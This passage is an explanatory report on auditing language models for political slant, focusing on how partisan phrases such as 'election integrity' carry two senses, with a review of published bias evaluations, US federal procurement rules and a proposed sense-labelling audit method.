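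Languages with little text online may offer a natural test, because a government's preferred use of a term could dominate more easily in them than in English. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

Existing studies of training data and model outputs compare opinions rather than word meanings. Ceron and colleagues measured whether training documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as more environmental protection or restrictive migration rules. They also asked models about 239 statements from European voting guides and collected 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight policies, the models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data.

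With only eight policies, the individual correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 was 0.46 to 0.98, and the correlation for Pythia was not significant. The positions in the four main training datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between datasets. A model would therefore match another model's training data almost as well as its own.

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, ran a similar comparison on 32 US Supreme Court cases. They searched open datasets for documents about each case and had a language model rate how much each document supported the court's decision. Two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training set. Both matched Dolma significantly better than they matched Democratic or Republican survey respondents.

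But GPT-4o also matched Dolma better than it matched the survey groups, possibly because large web collections resemble each other. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-4o was trained on. So a close match with a dataset isn't enough to show that the dataset caused a model's opinions.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) sets out a test that keeps a political question the same but swaps in terms associated with one side or the other, which can show whether a model responds to partisan word choice. To find which meaning a model gives a phrase by default, a test would instead need to keep the phrase fixed and examine how the model interprets it.

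### What later training changes

A language model first learns to predict text, which produces the base model. It is then usually trained further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, which produces a chatbot called the instruction-tuned model. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences.

The base model often took a side, but not always the same one. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". This is some of the best evidence that a base model can have partisan defaults that vary by subject. However, it concerns political positions rather than word meanings, and both sides could disagree about Medicare for All while agreeing on what the term means.

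The instruction-tuned model answered the political prompts with neutral descriptions or lists of arguments. Its scores along the party direction ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, a much narrower range than the base model's −0.50 to 1.25. But Tam fitted that direction to the instruction-tuned model, so the base model's scores can't be read as left or right, and the models' answers are better evidence of the change than their scores.

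To see whether the partisan patterns had disappeared, Tam broke the model's internal numbers into thousands of components and identified five with recognisable political content. Some of these were active in the base model on a few of the 84 prompts, but none was active in the instruction-tuned model on any of them. Tam then switched on two of the components. With the one for anti-Biden rhetoric on, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruction-tuned model still described their purpose.

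Tam concludes that later training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the text the model writes. "Cuts" is probably too strong, because in *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing the same instruction-tuned model along the whole party direction produced partisan text. Later training seems to make the connection harder to activate, and Tam also describes the resulting neutrality as fragile.

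Later training can also add a slant. In OLMo 3's later training data, political documents were rarer than in the main training data, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.29 to 1 among the example answers. On five of the eight policies, the position in those examples was significantly stronger than in the main training data. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way, so later training mostly strengthened an existing tendency. Xu and colleagues, who studied earlier models, found no significant correlation between models' opinions and their later training data.

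A model can sound even-handed and still use one party's meaning of a disputed phrase. For example, a chatbot asked about election integrity laws could list arguments for and against requiring identification at the polls without mentioning access to voting. The answer would cover both sides of the identification debate but still use "election integrity" in the Republican sense.

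## Auditing a language model when political words have two senses

An audit that only checks for balance would miss that the parties use the same phrase in different senses, and one that counts party phrases could get the direction of a model's slant wrong. Suppose an auditor asks a model 20 plainly worded questions about voting rules, ten times each. "Election integrity" appears in 60 of the 200 answers, and the auditor's word list classifies it as a Republican phrase, so the model seems to lean right. But when the auditor reads those 60 answers, he finds the Democratic sense, access for eligible voters, in 45 of them and the Republican sense, keeping out illegitimate ballots, in only 15. The model's use of the phrase therefore leans left.

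### Where existing audits depend on political words

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used the method closest to a plain word count. He picked out the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of Democrats and the 1,000 most typical of Republicans in remarks made in Congress from 2010 to 2022. The Democratic phrases include "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican ones include "southern border" and "balanced budget". He then had 28 models write about 27 policy topics and 290 public figures, which produced about 5,160 short texts per model.

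Rozado ranked the phrases with Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which grows as the parties' rates of use move apart. If Republicans used a phrase 300 times and Democrats used it 100 times, in a million two-word phrases from each party, the standard form of the statistic would be about 100. If both used the phrase 200 times, the statistic would be 0, even if they meant opposite things by the phrase.

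If both parties use a phrase with two senses equally often, the list leaves it out, and the audit can't detect which sense a model uses more. If one party uses the phrase more, the audit counts every use as that party's, even when the model uses the other party's sense. Republicans came to use "election integrity" as a fixed label, so a list could classify it as Republican, depending on which years of text it was built from.

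The score compares how often a model uses the 2,000 phrases with how often each party does:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of relative frequencies differ and is 0 when they match. A negative score means the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats'. All 20 chatbots scored below zero. The six base models also scored below zero, but closer to it.

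One misclassified phrase among 2,000 would usually change this score little, unless the model used it constantly. Rozado also dropped phrases that were uncommon in the *New York Times*, since they might be peculiar to Congress. He then tried the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where the score correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. This is good evidence for the list as a whole, but it doesn't validate each phrase. And a chatbot explaining a debate may use both sides' phrases without adopting either side's view.

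A word's party lean doesn't always hold from one setting to another. *Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo, 2021) compared speech in the House of Representatives with presidential debates and found that only 59% of 2,408 words were more typical of the same party in both. Words with a stronger party lean were more likely to keep it, which supports Rozado's decision to use only the most distinctive phrases.

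Rozado averaged the phrase score with three others: the political leaning of the models' policy recommendations, their tone towards public figures, and their answers to political orientation tests. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled the recommendations and the tone. Unlike a word list, it could take context into account, but its labels depend on how it interprets disputed phrases.

Companies have also moved towards grading whole answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

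- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, meaning less biased, than OpenAI's earlier ones.

This design handles disputed phrases better than a word count, because the grader evaluates what an answer covers and the five versions show how much wording affects the result. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to check the grader. However, someone has to decide which version counts as conservative, and "How can we protect election integrity?" might be labeled that way although a Democrat could easily ask it. If the grader and the tested model both use the same sense of a phrase, the grader may also fail to detect that an answer leaves out the other sense.

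A grader applying the rule against dismissing the user's view could even penalise a careful answer. OpenAI's example of this bias is putting the user's phrase in scare quotes. An answer explaining that people use "election integrity" in two ways would probably also put the phrase in quotation marks, and the grader would have to distinguish those from scare quotes.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a Democratic policy and one for an essay in favour of the Republican alternative. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request. On the first of these measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. (Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the method matters more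 here than the ranking.)

Comparing answers to paired prompts makes it easy to spot a model that writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. It is less suited to finding an assumption that both answers share. If an auditor requested essays defending each party's record on election integrity, two equally detailed essays about illegitimate ballots might pass, even though the Democratic one would leave out much of that party's usual argument about access to voting.

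Anthropic trains Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. It acknowledges that a simpler test, such as comparing length, would miss persuasive wording. But "election integrity" is hard to classify as neutral or loaded because neither party objects to the phrase.

To check its grader, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments of helpfulness with GPT-5's. The two models agreed 92% of the time, and human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Chance alone would produce high agreement because most pairs passed. For example, two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. The models could also agree because they default to the same sense of a political word, and Anthropic doesn't report the human graders' politics.

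Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of language models' answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments, comparing anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

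Raters may read a disputed phrase in their own party's sense, or react to the phrase without considering what it means in that answer. The study's best safeguard is that it used raters from both parties, since a misreading peculiar to one party could hardly explain a result that both agree on. But the study measures perceived slant, so it can't show whether a rater objected to an answer's wording, its meaning or a fact the rater disliked. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced perceived slant, especially among Republicans, but it could have done so by changing the answers' wording or their content.

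Some newer audits report more than one score. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures models on two dimensions, only one of which is partisan orientation, and doesn't ask them to play a political role. Separating topics or dimensions avoids combining different kinds of behaviour in one number, but it doesn't reveal which sense of a phrase a model used.

### What federal buyers require

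Political neutrality is now a contract requirement for companies that sell language models to US agencies. Under the truth-seeking principle in Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The order's second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and prohibits developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

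In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending for the White House. Any new contract for a language model must include terms on both principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

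Under the memo, agencies must request documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, along with a way for users to report biased outputs. Bias tests are optional, but an agency that wants more evidence can ask for test results, and the memo gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. The agency can also ask how the model performs on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones.

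The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, contains a contract clause that requires bias evaluations, including prompt-pair and ambiguity tests "where feasible". By default, the AI system's answers must not favour a party or viewpoint, or "intentionally embed partisan framing" when someone asks for general information. Contractors must verify each year that the system still complies. If a contractor doesn't correct a failure, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The rules don't yet cover management and operating contracts, which the department uses to run most of its laboratories.

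It is unclear how this clause would apply to a disputed phrase. A model that always interpreted "election integrity" in one party's sense might break the rule against favouring a viewpoint by default. But if it had learned that interpretation from its training text, nobody would have embedded the framing intentionally. The clause also doesn't define an ambiguity test, so a contractor could run one without including any phrase that the parties use differently.

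The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has proposed stricter terms. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June 17 draft would require contractors to "ensure" that models comply, whereas an earlier draft required only commercial efforts. The government could run automated tests without warning, and would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it used a finding of bias to justify action against the contractor. If a benchmark counted party phrases, the contractor might not discover an error like the one in the "election integrity" example until then.

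The clause was still a draft on August 3, when PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, submitted comments on it. GSA doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

### A procedure that labels the sense

To avoid the error in the example, an auditor has to record what a phrase means each time the model uses it. This takes much more work than counting, so it makes sense to start with a short list of terms whose party difference has already passed checks for sampling noise, word frequency and topic. "Suppression" is a reasonable candidate because it stood out on Reddit by two measures, while "appears" is a poor one despite its large distance.

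The auditor should finalize the list before seeing any answers and include a control such as "polling place", which both parties probably use the same way. If the control shows a large party difference, something is probably wrong with the prompts or labels.

Each question then needs several wordings:

| Wording | Example | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | What rules should states set for casting and checking ballots? | Whether the model introduces the phrase itself, and in which sense |
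| The phrase alone | How should states protect election integrity? | Which sense the model assumes |
| Democratic usage | How should states protect election integrity so that every eligible voter can cast a ballot? | Whether the model follows a clue to the access sense |
| Republican usage | How should states protect election integrity so that illegitimate ballots don't count? | Whether the model follows a clue to the other sense |

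The 200 answers in the example were responses to plain descriptions, so the phrase came from the model rather than the prompt. The auditor should report the results for each wording separately, because pooling them would mix the model's default with its response to clues in the wording.

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor needs several answers to each one. But ten answers to one question tell the auditor less than one answer to each of ten questions, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. A standard correction is

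effective number of answers = number of answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.5, then 20 questions asked ten times each are worth about 36 independent answers. Asking 100 questions twice each also produces 200 answers, but they are worth about 133.

Next, people from both parties label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For each use of the phrase, they mark whether it means access, keeping out illegitimate ballots, or both, or whether the meaning is unclear. The instructions should define the senses without naming a party, so that raters don't base their labels on a guess about which side the answer favours.

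Suppose a Democratic and a Republican rater each label 45 of the 60 uses as access and 15 as keeping out illegitimate ballots, and they agree on 54 of the uses, or 90%. With those proportions, they would agree on 62.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.73

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters can discuss the remaining six cases, but the auditor should keep the raters' original labels. If Democrats and Republicans consistently interpret the same sentences differently, that is a finding about the phrase, and a majority vote would hide it.

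The raters also need to read the 140 answers that don't contain "election integrity", because a model could write at length about illegitimate ballots without using the phrase. For all 200 answers, the raters record separately whether the model takes a side on a policy. An answer can use "election integrity" to mean access and still support stricter identification rules, or it can describe both parties' proposals and support neither.

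In the example, suppose 24 answers favour a proposal backed mainly by Democrats, 16 favour one backed mainly by Republicans and 160 take no side. The report would then give three results:

| Result | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word choice: answers containing "election integrity" | 30% | 18% to 46% |
| Sense: uses that mean access | 75% | 57% to 87% |
| Stance: answers favouring Democratic proposals minus those favouring Republican ones | 4 points | −10 to 18 points |

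These intervals assume a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question. The model clearly uses the phrase more often in the access sense, but there is little evidence that it favours either party's policies. Combining the results into one score would hide this difference.

### Comparing the model with each party

A preference for the access sense is easier to interpret alongside the parties' own usage. The auditor can take, say, 200 uses of the phrase from each party's writing, mix them with the model's answers and have the same raters label everything. Suppose 80% of Democratic uses and 15% of Republican uses mean access. The model's 75% then falls between the two:

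position = (model − Republicans) ÷ (Democrats − Republicans) = (0.75 − 0.15) ÷ (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.92

On this scale, 0 matches the Republican mix of senses and 1 matches the Democratic mix. The interval for the model's share, 57% to 87%, corresponds to positions from 0.65 to 1.11. The true uncertainty is a little larger because the parties' shares are estimates too.

This scale works only when the parties differ clearly. If their shares were 50% and 45%, the same model would have a position of 6, which would mean very little. The party text should also cover the same subjects as the prompts, and the auditor should state its source, such as members of Congress or Reddit users.

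When a user's question makes clear whether a word has its Democratic or Republican sense, a good answer uses that sense. When the meaning is unclear, the model can explain both senses or ask which one the user means. A position of 0.5, midway between the parties, is therefore not necessarily the goal. A model could reach it by choosing each sense at random half the time, which wouldn't make any single answer better.

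### Why an automatic grader needs its own test

Human raters are too slow for an audit with thousands of answers, so most auditors will want software to do some of the labelling. They could use an embedding model to turn each use of "election integrity" into a vector, then check whether that vector is closer to the average vector for Democratic uses or the average for Republican uses.

However, as with distances between the parties, topic, length and style can distort the comparison. A chatbot's prose could be closer to one party's text just because that text is more formal. Cosine similarity is also poor at detecting disagreement. Sloman and colleagues used word2vec to find pairs of words with similar meanings, one typical of each party, and the closest matches included "support" and "oppose", "give" and "deny", and "bad" and "good". A grader based on such vectors could therefore confuse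 an argument with its rebuttal. (More recent encoders may do better, but the auditor would have to check.)

A language model can read the whole answer and explain its label. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, argue that such models can identify policy positions in political texts better than human experts and at a scale experts can't match. That is a good reason to try one, but identifying a party's position on taxes is a different task from identifying what a disputed phrase means.

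*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. If an audit used a model with such uneven errors to classify answers, a balanced set could look slanted.

Capable graders can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts, where GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade because it put more weight on substance.

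An auditor can test a grader on sentences whose sense is known. Half should use "election integrity" to mean access to voting, and half to mean keeping out illegitimate ballots. Each half should include sentences in typically Democratic, typically Republican and chatbot-like styles, so that the grader can't get the sense right by recognising the style. With 100 sentences per sense, a measured accuracy of 90% for either sense has a margin of error of about six points.

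The auditor can then correct for the grader's errors. Suppose it recognises 70% of access uses but also mislabels 10% of the other uses as access. Of the 60 uses in the example, it would label about 33 as access: 31.5 of the 45 real ones and 1.5 of the other 15. That makes 55%, well below the true 75%. The correction is

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate) = (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.75

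This correction works only if the grader makes errors on the model's answers at the same rates as on the test sentences, so people should also label a random sample of the model's answers. If their labels don't match the corrected estimate, the test sentences were probably too easy or too different from the model's writing.

### Readers may still hear a party in the phrase

Word choice still matters after the senses are labelled. A reader might take "election integrity" as a sign of Republican sympathies even in an answer about longer voting hours. If so, the original word count of 60 does reflect how the model's answers sound to readers, even though it is not an accurate measure of what those answers mean.

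Sloman and colleagues tested whether people can recognise a speaker's party from single words. They began with 75 words that one party used more often than the other in the House, and 147 participants guessed the right party 58.6% of the time. Some of these words named subjects that people associate with a party, so the next experiments tried to hold meaning constant.

In one experiment, 96 people saw pairs of related words and picked the word more typical of a given party. They were right 52% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance in the main test. The pairs they recognised most easily included "illegal" and "undocumented". But the list also contained opposites that word2vec had treated as similar, so the words in some pairs still differed in meaning.

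The researchers then chose 25 pairs of synonyms by hand, such as "kinds" (more Democratic) and "types" (more Republican). Accuracy was 53% for single words and 57% when another group saw lists of five words from the same party. People correctly identified 65% of the Republican lists but only 50% of the Democratic ones, the rate expected from guessing.

Word choice alone is therefore a weak signal of party, at least for ordinary words without context. A well-known political phrase could be a stronger signal. The surrounding sentence could also strengthen a word's effect by reinforcing the association, or weaken it by making the speaker's real position obvious. In *The Politics of Synonyms*, an article about the study, Kish (2021) reports Oppenheimer's suggestion that people may notice the other party's verbal cues more easily than their own. This is another reason to use raters from both parties.

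An auditor could measure how the phrase "election integrity" affects raters' judgments of a model's answers. Half the raters would see the original answers, and the other half would see the same answers with the phrase replaced by a plain description of what it means in context. If the first group rated the answers as more Republican, the difference would come from the phrase. The auditor could report this effect alongside the results for sense and stance.

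### Keeping the list of terms current

Any list of disputed terms will become outdated, as the change in "certification" in the congressional newsletters suggests. Sloman and colleagues used only text from recent years for this reason, but too short a period would have given them too few examples, and an auditor faces the same trade-off.

Selecting the terms again each year would fit the Department of Energy's annual checks. But replacing the whole list every year could change the score of a model that had stayed the same. Keeping some terms fixed and replacing others would show how much of a new result comes from the list.

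*Bridging Dictionary* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2024) is a ready-made source of candidate terms, built to help journalists see how Democrats and Republicans use political terms. The printable edition has 796 entries, and users can look up other terms on a website. The dictionary uses tweets from around the 2020 election, which Jiang and Beeferman had already used to train a copy of GPT-2 for each party. For each term, the system randomly selects up to 50 tweets from each party, and gpt-3.5-turbo summarises how the term is used in them.

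The summaries are useful because readers can check them against the sampled tweets, which the website displays. The system gives the language model these tweets without party labels, so the model can't simply repeat a stereotype about a named party, though it could still infer the party from the tweets. Jiang and colleagues interviewed one journalist, who found the summaries and statistics helpful and relied on the tweets to back them up, but they hadn't yet measured the summaries' accuracy.

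Fifty tweets are also a small sample. If 5% of a party's tweets use a term in a particular sense, a sample of 50 has about an 8% chance of including none of those tweets. If the true share is 30%, the sample share can easily fall anywhere from 17% to 43%. A summary written from these tweets could therefore miss a sense or make a minority use sound typical.

How the dictionary chooses its entries is a bigger problem for auditors. A term qualifies for the printed edition if both parties use it often enough and they differ significantly in how often they use it or in the tone of their tweets. An editor sets the thresholds. A phrase that both parties use equally often and in the same tone, but in different senses, wouldn't qualify. "Election integrity" could be such a phrase. Auditors can use the dictionary as a source of terms and of draft definitions for human raters to correct, but they shouldn't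 treat it as a complete list.

### Balance between two usages is not accuracy

A model could use both senses of "election integrity" equally often and still get its facts wrong. For example, it might explain the access sense and the security sense fairly, then tell the user that fraud is widespread in American elections. Robinette and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly found it to be rare. An answer that reports this isn't biased towards Democrats, even if Republicans are more likely to object to it.

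An answer about the word "stolen" would be balanced but misleading if it gave equal weight to the claim that the 2020 election was stolen and to its denial. An audit therefore needs a separate accuracy check, in which people compare the factual claims in each answer with reliable evidence before they see how the answer was labeled for sense or stance.

Federal rules treat truth-seeking and neutrality as separate principles but don't explain what to do when a true answer seems partisan to many users. Disputed phrases make this harder because an apparent disagreement about facts may partly be about meaning. "Did the law improve election integrity?" could have one correct answer if it means "Did more eligible voters cast ballots?" and another if it means "Did fewer ineligible people vote?" An auditor would need to determine which question the model was answering before marking the answer right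 or wrong.
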